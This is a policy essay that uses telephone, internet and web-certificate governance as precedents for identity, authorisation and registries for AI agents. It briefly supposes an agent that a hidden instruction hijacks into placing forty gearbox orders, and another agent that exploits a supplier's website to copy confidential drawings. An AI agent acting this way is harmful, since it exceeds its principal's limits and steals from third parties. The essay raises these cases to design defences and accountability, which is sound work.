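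Bell's parent company, AT&T, bought up rivals until the Justice Department threatened it with an antitrust case. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, replied with a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment. In it, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies without federal approval, and to connect independents to its long-distance lines.

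The Kingsbury Commitment did not require AT&T to connect local calls between rival networks in the same town, so the smaller network remained a poor choice for most customers. Congress made mergers easier in 1921, and most towns ended up with one telephone company. An AI company could make a similarly narrow promise, for example by letting rivals' agents send messages to its platform but not sharing its reputation records. The promise would do little for competition if suppliers cared mainly about reputation.

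The Communications Act of 1934 accepted monopoly and regulated it. It created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and treated telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone who asks, on reasonable terms and without unreasonable discrimination. The law had long put similar duties on railways and ferries. The FCC could also order carriers to connect with each other. Telephone service spread to about nine in ten American households by 1970, though rising incomes would have brought much of that growth anyway.

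AT&T's duty to carry everyone's calls did not extend to connecting everyone's equipment. Its terms banned customers from attaching devices it had not supplied, which it said might harm the network. In 1968 the FCC struck down this ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone system. AT&T then required customers to use a protective connector that it supplied. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with published technical standards, and manufacturers could register any device that met them. Customers could then buy modems and answering machines from the supplier of their choice.

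This is a useful model for operators that say outside agents endanger their systems. They may well be right, but a published test and an independent register could establish which agents are safe without leaving the decision to the operator. Agents would need retesting far more often than telephones, though, because a telephone's behavior stays the same while an agent's can change with each model update.

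Competition in long-distance service took longer. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, arguing that the company used its control of local lines to hold back rivals. The eventual settlement broke up AT&T, then the largest company in the country. On 1 January 1984, ninety years after the second patent expired, AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms, and kept its long-distance business.

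Number portability was much less drastic. Until the 1990s, customers who changed local telephone companies usually had to give up their number. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local companies to let them keep it, and mobile customers gained the same right in 2003. A neutral administrator runs the database that companies use to route calls to numbers that have moved.

With a similar right, the workshop could move its agent's identifier to another platform, but its reputation would be harder to move. A telephone number only has to point to the right line, whereas a record of 200 purchases includes the old platform's judgements about which disputes were the workshop's fault, and a new platform may not trust those judgements.

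### Caller-ID authentication

The telephone network's system for showing who vouches for a call is the closest existing match to an identity system for agents. Internet calling made it easy to display a false number, a practice called spoofing. In response, American telephone companies sign calls electronically under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN.

Suppose a garage in Ohio calls a customer. The garage's telephone company creates a digital record containing the garage's number, the company's own identity and a grade from A to C for how much it knows about the caller. It signs the record with a secret key, adds the address of the matching public key, and sends both with the call. The customer's telephone company uses the public key to check that the record is genuine and unaltered. It can then feed the result into software that may block the call or label it as suspicious.

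The grade is called an attestation. The middle column below follows the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), and the last column gives a rough equivalent for an agent.

| Attestation | What the telephone company asserts | Equivalent for an agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | The platform knows the principal and has verified that the agent belongs to it |
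| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | The platform knows the principal but has not verified the agent |
| C | It cannot vouch for the caller, for example because the call came through an international gateway | The platform is passing on a request from an agent it cannot vouch for |

Even an A gives limited information. The framework can help show that a number is false, but it does not identify the caller to the person answering, as the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) points out. It also does not cover authorisation. The A on the garage's call does not show whether the employee on the line may agree a price, and a supplier would want to know the same about the workshop's agent.

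Government and industry divide the work of provision. Engineers in an internet standards group and a telecommunications industry alliance wrote the framework's technical rules. Congress called for "speedy implementation" in the TRACED Act of 2019 (quoted in Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). The FCC then required telephone companies to use the framework on networks that run on internet technology. It also keeps a database of companies and their plans for stopping illegal robocalls, and companies may not accept calls from a company that isn't listed.

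An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides who may sign calls. It chose the company iconectiv to issue the tokens that telephone companies need to get a signing certificate. As of April 2026, eleven approved organisations issued the certificates. Telephone companies pay for the system, with yearly fees for 2026 ranging from $450 for the smallest companies to $97,500 for the largest (STI-GA, 2026).

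The legal mandate was a major reason companies joined. STI-GA added just over 100 companies in 2024 and more than 550 in 2025, most of them after the FCC ordered every company to sign with its own certificate. By the end of 2025, more than 1,900 were taking part. An agent registry with optional verification, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, would lack this legal pressure to join.

#### How well it works

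Many phone calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports that 38.0% arrived signed, the lowest share in 18 months. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 30.1% arrived with full attestation (A), 3.3% with partial attestation (B) and 8.3% with gateway attestation (C). TransNexus sells call-protection software and counts calls reaching its own customers, so the national figures may differ.

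TNS (2026), another company that sells protection against robocalls, reports that the seven biggest carriers sign about 85% of the calls they exchange with other carriers, while the rest sign around 20%. One reason is that older switching equipment strips out the signature partway through a call. The FCC has proposed giving networks with such equipment two years to upgrade or authenticate calls in another way, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. New protocols for agents would not have to pass through decades-old switches, but the smallest suppliers would probably still be the last to adopt them.

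The top grade, A, is also an unreliable sign that a caller is honest. TNS found that 17% of the calls it confirmed as spoofed had an A. Companies and trade groups have given the FCC higher figures. In one, 48% of illegal calls had an A. In another, more than half of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers had an A or a B. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

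These figures measure different things. The 48% can include callers who broke the law from their own numbers, in which case the A was correct. An agent registry would have the same limitation, since a fraudster with a properly registered company could pass every identity check. The spoofed calls are a more direct failure, because a telephone company vouched for something false. Telephone companies choose the grades themselves and earn money from the calls. One firm, which sells verification services, told the FCC that telephone companies are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Despite the firm's commercial interest, its point about incentives is sound, and it would apply equally to an AI platform that earned a fee on each purchase and vouched for its own customers' agents.

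Removing the worst offenders could help a great deal, since 25 carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls in one analysis submitted to the FCC. But STI-GA told the FCC that the only companies whose tokens it had permanently revoked on its own initiative were those that failed to pay their fees or to supply the revenue data used to calculate them. In 2025 it revoked 99 tokens for unpaid fees and 99 for missing data. It had also revoked tokens after FCC enforcement, and it said that companies facing complaints about false attestation grades had corrected the problem. A false grade is harder to prove than an unpaid fee because it takes an investigation, which may lead to a dispute with a member of the industry that funds STI-GA.

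Robocalls remain common. Americans received just under 3.8 billion in October 2025, the fewest since December 2023, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). By June 2026 the monthly total was back above 4.25 billion, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). These totals include legitimate calls, such as appointment reminders, and nobody knows how many robocalls there would have been without signing. Still, the totals suggest that authentication alone does not solve the problem. STI-GA says it was never meant to, and points to faster tracing as the benefit, since each signature identifies the company that put the call on the network.

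#### Who should step in, and when

The FCC began with roughly the policy that Chan recommends for most agent infrastructure, which is to let industry build it and watch for failure. In 2020 it declined to intervene in STI-GA's governance because it did not yet know the "nature and scope of the problems that may arise". In May 2026 it proposed to require STI-GA to vet companies before giving them tokens, act on informal evidence of abuse and report on its enforcement every quarter. Six years was a long wait when fraud was already happening, though regulators in 2020 could hardly have known that STI-GA would expel companies mostly for unpaid fees and missing revenue data.

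The public part of the system has failed too. During the federal government shutdown of 2025, iconectiv could not finish vetting new companies because the FCC's databases were offline or out of date. In December 2024, the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 registrations from its robocall database, but by the end of 2025 only seven companies had faced losing their tokens as a result. Many of the others had no token, and some had quickly registered again.

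Agents would strain such a system more because they act so fast. The FCC asked whether ten business days would be long enough for STI-GA to review evidence and act, but the workshop's hijacked agent could order forty gearboxes in a few minutes. An agent registry would need the power to suspend an identifier at once and hear the appeal afterwards. It would also need someone on duty to restore the workshop's agent quickly if the suspension was a mistake.

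Regulators also have a power over telephone companies that they lack over agents. Callers need telephone numbers, and the FCC controls access to American ones. In November 2026 it required new national-security certifications for direct access to numbers, both from internet-calling companies that already had it and from new applicants, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. It also barred several Chinese telecom firms from direct access, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*. Agents need no such scarce resource, since software can generate new identifiers by the million. Expelling an agent from a registry would have little effect unless suppliers, banks or large platforms refused to deal with unregistered agents.

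Those suppliers and platforms would be in many countries from the start. STI-GA lets foreign companies sign calls from American numbers. Before it accepts signatures made under another country's system, it reviews that system's policies and arranges background checks on the people behind it. It expected at least one application for this kind of acceptance in 2026, eight years after its founding. A registry for agents would have to work across borders sooner, because the workshop's first order already went to a supplier abroad.

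## The internet as a precedent

The internet has worked across borders for decades, and people on both sides of the debate over agent infrastructure cite it. Companies built and ran much of the network while the American government was still paying for it, and the government kept some control over the naming system long after business had supposedly taken over. The usual short history, that the government built the internet and business then took it over, is therefore roughly right about who paid but misleading about who did the work.

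### From ARPANET to the 1995 handover

The US Defense Department's research agency began paying for ARPANET, the internet's main ancestor, in the late 1960s, and a private company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, built it. The agency allowed only official government business on the network. According to *Privatizations of the Internet* (Kesan, 2001), this restriction led to a separate commercial network, Telenet, in 1975. In 1979, ARPANET reached only 15 of the country's 120 university computer science departments. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, set up another network, CSNET, to connect the rest. Companies paid $30,000 a year and universities $5,000 or less, and CSNET eventually covered its own costs.

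In 1986 NSF opened NSFNET, a backbone (a long-distance network that joins smaller ones) linking its supercomputer centres. Traffic soon overwhelmed it, and in 1987 NSF invited bids to rebuild and run it. Three bids met the technical requirements, at $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. NSF took the cheapest, although it did not have the best technical score. It came from Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, together with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The bid was low because IBM offered $10 million in equipment and services, the State of Michigan offered $5 million, and MCI gave a discount worth another $5 million.

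Merit managed the network, IBM supplied the routers and software, MCI supplied the lines, and NSF set the rules. Merit's final report on the project, *NSFNET*, explains what IBM and MCI wanted. IBM's big computers connected badly to university networks, and the company needed to learn the internet's protocols. MCI was known for voice calls and wanted a reputation in data. Both gave more than their agreements required.

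NSF paid $57.9 million for the backbone over seven and a half years. According to Kesan, the whole NSFNET program cost more than $200 million, and other public sources, such as states and state universities, probably spent more than $2 billion on networking. Public money thus supported many of the early users as well as the network. A government that funded only an agent registry would be doing far less than the United States did for the internet.

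#### The dispute over commercial traffic

NSF's acceptable-use policy limited the backbone to traffic that supported research and education. It allowed announcements of new products for researchers, "but not advertising of any kind", according to the text in Living Internet's *Acceptable Use Policy*. The legal database Lexis could serve law students over the backbone but not Apple's lawyers. The regional networks found this awkward. One Merit manager asked whether a network with Ford as a customer would have to build a second internet for it.

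NSF knew that its policy would push companies to build their own backbones, and several did. At a 1990 workshop, Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, distinguished commercialization from privatization, which the short history does not do. The workshop report, published by the RFC Editor, defines commercialization as letting companies use and supply the network, and privatization as ending the government's role in providing or subsidizing it. A government can therefore commercialize a network while continuing to provide or subsidize it.

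In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a nonprofit company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), to run the backbone. The next year ANS set up a for-profit subsidiary that sold commercial connections using the same infrastructure, which gave customers a way around the ban on commercial traffic that ANS was enforcing. Rival networks, which had formed the Commercial Internet Exchange, complained that ANS had an unfair advantage, according to a Belfer Center paper. Congress held hearings, NSF's inspector general found problems with the network's management, and in late 1992 NSF relaxed the ban. An AI company that ran an agent registry under a government contract would be in much the same position as ANS if it also sold agents.

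In 1993, after receiving more than 240 pages of comments from industry, NSF chose a new design in which several commercial backbones would meet at exchange points. Every regional network missed the October 1994 deadline for moving to a commercial backbone. They finished moving over the next six months, and NSF shut down its own backbone on 30 April 1995. By then it reached more than 50,000 networks in 93 countries, up from 217 networks in July 1988.

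A 1989 bill from Senator Al Gore would already have phased out the public network once commercial ones could meet researchers' needs. But nobody settled the terms on which the commercial backbones would connect to each other. In 1997 UUNET, one of the largest, told smaller networks that they would have to pay for connections that had been free. Kesan blames flaws in the privatization process for the weak competition among backbones that followed. NSF had the most power to demand fair terms before it shut down its backbone, when every regional network still depended on it.

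### How the internet gets its standards

The designers of NSFNET chose TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses, partly because they were the only available ones that no company owned. The wider US government then backed a rival set, OSI. From 1990 it required federal agencies to buy network equipment that supported OSI, but products were late and expensive, and agencies kept using TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. Officials had chosen the wrong standard for a young technology, but the mistake did little lasting damage because agencies could ignore it.

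The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986 as a meeting of government-funded researchers, now maintains TCP/IP and many other protocols. It has no members and takes no formal votes. An engineer who wants a new standard writes a draft, and a working group that anyone can join debates it, mostly by email. The group's chairs decide whether it has reached "rough consensus", meaning the group has addressed every serious objection even if some people still disagree. A steering group then reviews the draft, and the RFC Editor publishes it. Anyone who thinks the process was unfair can appeal.

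Most of the cost is engineers' time, which their employers pay for. This gives large companies an advantage, since they can send dozens of people to work on a protocol for years, while the packaging workshop can't send anyone. The IETF's own budget comes from meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that gets much of its income from the organisation that runs .org web addresses, so .org registration fees help pay for internet standards.

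IETF standards are voluntary, so they take effect only if companies build them into their products, which may take a long time. The IETF published IPv6, which provides vastly more internet addresses than the older IPv4, in December 1995. Thirty years later, just under half of Google's users connected with it. A network that adopted IPv6 early still needed IPv4 to reach everyone else, so it bore the expense of running both and gained little. The IETF has now begun work on identifying agents, and a good design could face the same delay unless the first few suppliers benefit from adopting it.

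### Names, numbers and ICANN

The domain name system translates names such as ibm.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Two companies can't both have ibm.com, so somebody has to keep the definitive list. In 1993 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the job to a private company, Network Solutions, under a five-year agreement. The agreement, *Network Information Services Manager(s) for NSFNET and the NREN* (1993), put the total cost at about $4.2 million. Network Solutions was the only registrar for .com, .org, .net and .edu, as a federal court explained in *PGMedia, Inc. v. Network Solutions, Inc* (1999).

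Registering a domain name was free at first because NSF paid for it. Then companies rushed to get .com names. Outside reviewers warned that NSF's bill would keep growing and recommended a fee, according to the Department of Justice's *Thomas v. Network Solutions, Inc* brief. From September 1995 a new name cost $100 for two years and $50 a year after that. Network Solutions kept 70%, and the other 30% went into a fund for the internet's "intellectual infrastructure".

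Some registrants sued. In April 1998 a judge ruled that the 30% was an illegal tax because Congress had never authorized it. Congress soon authorized it retroactively, and an appeals court accepted this. By then the National Science Foundation had already dropped the 30% and announced that it would not renew the agreement, because registration now paid for itself. Anyone who wants to fund free registry lookups with a levy on AI developers should probably get legislation passed before collecting the money.

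NSF had given away something far more valuable than it realized. In 2000 the security company VeriSign agreed to buy Network Solutions for shares then worth about $21 billion. Many companies now compete to sell .com names, the most popular kind on the internet, but Verisign still keeps the central list and charges them for each entry. The US Commerce Department still caps that charge under an amended version of the 1993 agreement.

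#### What kind of body ICANN is

In 1998 the US government passed the job of coordinating internet names and numbers to a new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) state that it has no regulatory authority from any government. Its power comes from the contracts that companies must sign with it to run domains such as .org. Businesses, engineers, civil-society groups and users develop its policies, and governments advise. It is close to a consortium, though its participants do not own it.

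ICANN did part of its work under a contract with the Commerce Department until the contract expired on 1 October 2016 (Jett, 2016, *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community*). Since then, three kinds of outsider have been able to overrule ICANN, or at least hinder its work.

Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask an independent panel whether ICANN broke its own bylaws, and ICANN has agreed to treat the ruling as binding. The workshop had less recourse when a private registry removed its agent. However, CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* points out that applicants for new domains have won such rulings without getting the domain. Panels also aim to rule within six months, which is too slow for a workshop that needs a gearbox by Friday, though a panelist can recommend emergency relief sooner.

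The Empowered Community, a group of ICANN's main constituencies, can reject ICANN's budget or dismiss its whole board, according to the NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*. Because ICANN is a California nonprofit, it also answers to the state's courts and attorney general.

The attorney general's power mattered in 2020, when the Internet Society wanted to sell the nonprofit that runs .org to an investment firm, Ethos Capital. The sale needed ICANN's consent and would have turned the .org operator into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) record that its board discussed the sale about 30 times and heard many objections from .org users. On 15 April the attorney general urged ICANN to refuse and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. The board refused on 30 April. It gave several reasons, including the debt, so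 the letter may not have been decisive, but it probably made some difference. Oddly, the official best placed to intervene in a global system answered only to Californians.

One part of the naming system, the root servers, still has little formal oversight. Twelve organisations run these servers, which direct computers to the right list for each ending, such as .com. A working group has proposed an oversight council in which the operators would have 12 of the 24 votes. In October 2026 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee linked to the IETF, objected that the council could not hold the operators to account, according to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*. The board wants more outside groups on the council and an independent body to hear appeals. The operators have kept the servers running well for decades without such a council,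 which may be why the proposal took six years to write.

### How browsers police web certificates

When a person visits their bank's website, the browser needs to know that it has reached the bank rather than an impostor. It relies on a certificate, which works as follows:

1. The bank creates two matching keys, one public and one secret, and sends the public key to a certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates.
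2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the bank's domain name, for example by asking it to put a particular file on the site. It then signs a certificate linking the name to the public key.
3. When the browser connects, the site sends the certificate and uses the secret key to prove that the certificate belongs to it.
4. The browser checks the name, the expiry date and the signature. It also checks that the signature leads back to an authority on a list of trusted ones, and most big browsers look for evidence that the certificate is in a public log, where domain owners can spot fakes.
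5. If everything matches, the browser sets up an encrypted connection. If not, it shows a warning.

A basic certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain name. Fraudsters can get one for a fraudulent site, just as they can get an A grade for a call if they have a real telephone number.

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, maintain the most important lists of trusted certificate authorities. An authority that loses its place on these lists can sell almost nothing to ordinary websites, because visitors to its customers' sites will see warnings.

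In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed in July but told neither the public nor the browser makers. In late August an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had its own record of Google's real keys. Investigators later found that the false Google certificate had exposed about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, to possible spying. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar for its websites and had to take over the company's operations while it found replacements. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed the update that blocked DigiNotar's certificates in the Netherlands.

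Symantec was a much larger issuer than DigiNotar. Its brands accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015, so rejecting them all overnight would have broken a large part of the web. In 2017 Google's engineers said that Symantec had failed to supervise partners properly and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated. Chrome withdrew trust in stages during 2018, giving websites time to switch, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor. In November 2024 Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established issuer, after years of rule-breaking, although there was no known attack.

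Browser makers have been much stricter than STI-GA, the industry body that governs caller-ID signing. Certificate authorities do not fund the browser makers' lists of trusted authorities, and a browser that trusts a careless authority puts its own users at risk.

Certificate authorities and browser makers write rules through a consortium, the CA/Browser Forum. A new rule needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates' validity to about thirteen months. Apple imposed the limit anyway in 2020 and the other browser makers followed, so in practice the Forum's power depends on whether browser makers accept its decisions.

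This gives four organisations a lot of power. Google also issues certificates, so it judges its own competitors, and an authority that thinks it was removed unfairly has no independent panel to appeal to. The European Union limited this power with a 2024 law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that European governments approve, though browser makers can still take precautions after a security breach. Many security researchers opposed the law because it could protect another authority like DigiNotar. Their concern was reasonable, but so was the objection of governments that disliked leaving the whole matter to American organisations.

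### Let's Encrypt and the spread of HTTPS

For years most websites were not encrypted, because certificates cost money and were tedious to install. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority backed by Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several technology companies, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues certificates for free and lets websites use software to request, install and renew them automatically.

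About 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded at that time were encrypted, and by February 2020 81% were. Google's figures for Chrome are higher, at 95 to 99% since about 2020. By early 2020 Let's Encrypt served nearly 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible for the spread of encryption. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results in 2014, and hosting companies were turning on encryption for their customers. In July 2018 Chrome started marking every unencrypted page "Not secure". But Google could hardly have justified putting that label on millions of small sites if their owners had still needed to buy a certificate every year.

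### Why routing security spread slowly

Internet routing had a similar weakness, but no equivalent of the browser to warn users about it. Each of the internet's tens of thousands of networks announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass these announcements on, and traditionally nobody checked them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked out of the country, other networks accepted it, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

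The main defence is for the holder of a block of addresses to publish a signed record of which network may announce them, and for other networks to reject announcements that contradict it. The organisations that hand out internet addresses began offering these records around 2011.

Neither part benefits early adopters much. A signed record is useless until other networks check it. A network that does check takes on extra work and some risk of cutting off its own customers by mistake, while much of the benefit goes to the owners of addresses elsewhere. Adoption figures reflect this externality. Signed records did not cover half of the routes in the older and still dominant address system until May 2024, about thirteen years after they became available. By comparison, HTTPS rose from 40% to 81% of Firefox page loads in a little over four years.

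Progress sped up after several of the largest networks began rejecting false routes around 2019 and 2020. Because so much traffic passes through them, their decision protected many networks that had done nothing. Measurements by Kentik, a network-monitoring company, suggest that a route contradicting its record now spreads only a third to a half as far as it otherwise would. An attacker can still get past the check by pretending to be a neighbour of the rightful network.

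The weakness in routing also affects certificates. In February 2022, thieves diverted traffic meant for a server belonging to the Korean company Kakao. When a certificate authority checked who controlled the domain, its request went to the thieves, who obtained a valid certificate and stole about $1.9 million in cryptocurrency from users of the exchange KLAYswap. The CA/Browser Forum has since required authorities to check from several places on the internet. The Forum could fix the certificate side of the problem because browsers enforce its rules, but no organization has similar power over all the world's networks.

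### What this predicts for agents

HTTPS and routing security both depended on adoption by many independent organisations. HTTPS spread much faster than routing security because site owners benefited from adopting it, a few browser makers could penalise those who didn't, and the cost fell almost to zero. The table applies the first two conditions to agents.

| Infrastructure | Who benefits when one party adopts it | Who could insist on it | Closer precedent |
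|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of whom an agent acts for | The principal, if suppliers prefer verified agents | Large shops, banks and platforms | HTTPS |
| A common message protocol | Both sides, once enough others use it | Large platforms | HTTPS, after a slow start |
| Sharing reports of incidents | Mostly other companies and the public | Nobody at present | Routing |
| Watching for agents that harm strangers | Mostly the strangers | A few AI developers and cloud companies, for their own customers | Routing |

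Chan and colleagues suggest a certification system that would warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, as browsers warn users about sites without HTTPS. Finding someone to fill the browser's role is difficult. A single shop that turned away uncertified agents would lose sales to its competitors. A bank, or a company that protects thousands of websites, could apply the rule to all its customers at once and would risk much less by doing so.

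Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Let's Encrypt is cheap to run because a computer can check control of a domain name in seconds. Checking that a packaging workshop exists, and that its manager authorised an agent to spend €900, costs more because it requires official records and sometimes a person. Governments could lower that cost by opening their company registers and digital ID systems to automatic checks, much as Chan recommends.

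Monitoring looks more like routing, and waiting for every company to volunteer could easily take another thirteen years. It would be faster to start with the few AI developers and cloud companies whose systems run a large share of agents, as the routing security effort did with the largest networks. A government could require incident reporting from them by law or as a condition of its own contracts. This approach would still miss agents that people run on their own machines.

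## Identity: who vouches for an agent

A supplier that receives an order from the workshop's agent may want to check four things, all of which people tend to call "identity". Authentication establishes that the agent, or the company operating it, is the one it appears to be. Attribution ties the agent's actions to a principal who can answer for them. Authorisation proves that the principal has allowed this purchase within stated limits. Certification confirms a property of the agent itself, such as how well it resists hidden instructions.

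An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. A thief who copies the workshop's agent together with its secret keys will pass authentication. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives a medical example. An agent that a physician has authorised logs in to a patient portal with credentials that don't reliably show what it can't do. The portal opens every record to it, including a video that it can't process. The physician overlooks a routine caveat in the agent's answer and may treat the patient on incomplete evidence.

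| Check | Who can carry it out | What only a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Anyone who has the operator's public key | Nothing |
| Attribution | A bank, platform or registry | Confirmation that an official ID or company number is genuine and still valid |
| Authorisation | The principal, by signing a permission | Confirmation of who may sign for a company |
| Certification | A testing laboratory or auditor | Penalties for false certificates, and a legal duty to have one |

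Attribution depends most on government. A victim can sue only a legal person, and a company is a legal person because a state has entered it in a register. A private firm can compare a company manager's face with a passport photo, but only the issuing state can confirm that the passport is still valid. The state can confirm this, as Chan recommends, without running a registry of agents.

A company register shows who the directors are, but it is the workshop that gives the manager authority to spend €900, and the workshop can sign a statement confirming this. Certification mostly takes technical skill, which specialist laboratories probably have more of than ministries do, though TRUSTe's record is a good reason to have someone check the laboratories.

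### Requests signed by the operator

Websites mostly recognise automated visitors by the name a program gives for itself, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which is confusing when a cloud company rents out the same addresses to many customers. An IETF working group is developing a replacement called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

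1. The agent's operator creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address where the site can find the public key. It also has an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours away.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
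4. If the signature is valid, the site can treat the operator's web address as a name, and log, slow down or block requests that come under it.

The supplier and the operator need no earlier contact. The operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation because its web address stays the same. But a valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request, not who the operator is, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

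Web Bot Auth therefore provides little beyond authentication. If a large AI company signed requests for all its customers' agents, the supplier would learn which AI company signed a request but not which workshop the agent was working for.

The minimum signature covers the site but not the content of the request, so someone who got hold of a signed request could attach its signature to a different order on the same site until the signature expired. An operator can include a digital fingerprint of the content, but the draft doesn't require one because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A supplier that takes €900 orders should probably require one.

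Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and both companies have a large stake in the result. The working group has adopted Meunier and Major's draft, but the September 2026 version was not yet a standard.

### Delegation credentials

Many people get round the problem of authorisation by giving an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that this destroys accountability. If the workshop's agent logs in as the manager, the supplier's records show that the manager placed the order, and nobody can later prove that the agent did.

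A better starting point is OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar service read a traveller's bookings from an airline without learning the airline password. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth by having an identity provider, such as Google, vouch for the person signing in. South and colleagues extend both to agents. In the gearbox example, their design would work like this:

1. The manager signs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about the manager.
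2. The manager registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own token, with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. The manager signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether the manager has withdrawn it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the supplier, which verifies them and then accepts or refuses the order.

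The supplier can now reject a €950 order without relying on the agent's judgement. The limit holds even if a hidden instruction has taken over the agent, because the agent can't rewrite a token that the manager signed. But the limit would not stop the forty separate orders from the earlier example. To stop those, the token would have to allow only one gearbox in total, and someone would have to keep count across all forty suppliers.

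Writing good limits is also hard. A computer can reliably enforce a rule that an agent may not open the payroll folder, but not a rule that it must choose a sensible gearbox. South and colleagues suggest having an AI model translate plain instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They and NIST warn that people who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading them.

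Another difficulty arises when the workshop's agent hires a freight company's agent to arrange delivery. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, points out that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one service to another. No standard format exists for a longer chain of permissions, so the freight company can't easily check that the workshop's limits still apply.

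The design also depends on how reliable the underlying identity is. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account, which is enough to recognise a returning customer but may not lead to anyone a court can reach. NIST considers consumers' agents harder to handle than a company's own, because a business has little control over how a consumer's agent identifies itself.

### A registry of pseudonyms

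Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry that would let a supplier trust that someone is accountable for an agent without learning who that is. Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies met in August 2026 and worked out the proposal. The registry would issue a code for each agent, which they call a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*.

The registry also holds an agent profile, which would normally contain the principal's identity, what the agent may do and who approved it. The profile would normally also include an "agent bill of materials" that lists the AI models inside the agent, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent.

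For a €900 gearbox, the supplier might confirm only that the identifier exists. If the agent applied for €50,000 of trade credit, the supplier could also ask to see its authorisation or the principal's name. Hadfield and colleagues also suggest stricter requirements for activities such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

The comparison with a licence plate explains the main idea well. A witness to a hit-and-run can write down the number without knowing whose car it is, and the police can look up the owner. But a car shows the same plate to everyone, whereas existing identity standards also allow "pairwise" identifiers, which give each organisation a different code for the same customer. Pairwise codes would protect the workshop's trade secrets, since two suppliers could not tell from their records that they share a customer. They would also prevent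 the forty suppliers from noticing that one agent had placed all forty orders, and only the registry could make the connection.

A missing plate is also easy to spot, whereas an agent without an identifier can pass for a person with a browser.

#### From the victim to the principal

Suppose an agent shows its identifier to open a trade account with the supplier, then exploits a flaw in the supplier's website to copy another customer's confidential drawings. Under the registry design, the supplier could trace it as follows:

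1. The supplier finds the copying in its logs, along with the identifier the agent used to open the account. It also needs a signed request from the agent, because someone else could have copied the identifier.
2. It reports the theft to the registry, which confirms that the identifier is genuine but does not reveal the name behind it.
3. The supplier asks a court to order disclosure. In England this could be a Norwich Pharmacal order, which makes a third party that has become mixed up in wrongdoing identify the wrongdoer. The supplier has to show an arguable case and explain why it needs the name.
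4. The court sends the order to the data escrow, the neutral party that keeps the link between identifiers and names. The escrow releases the principal's name and any part of the profile the order covers.
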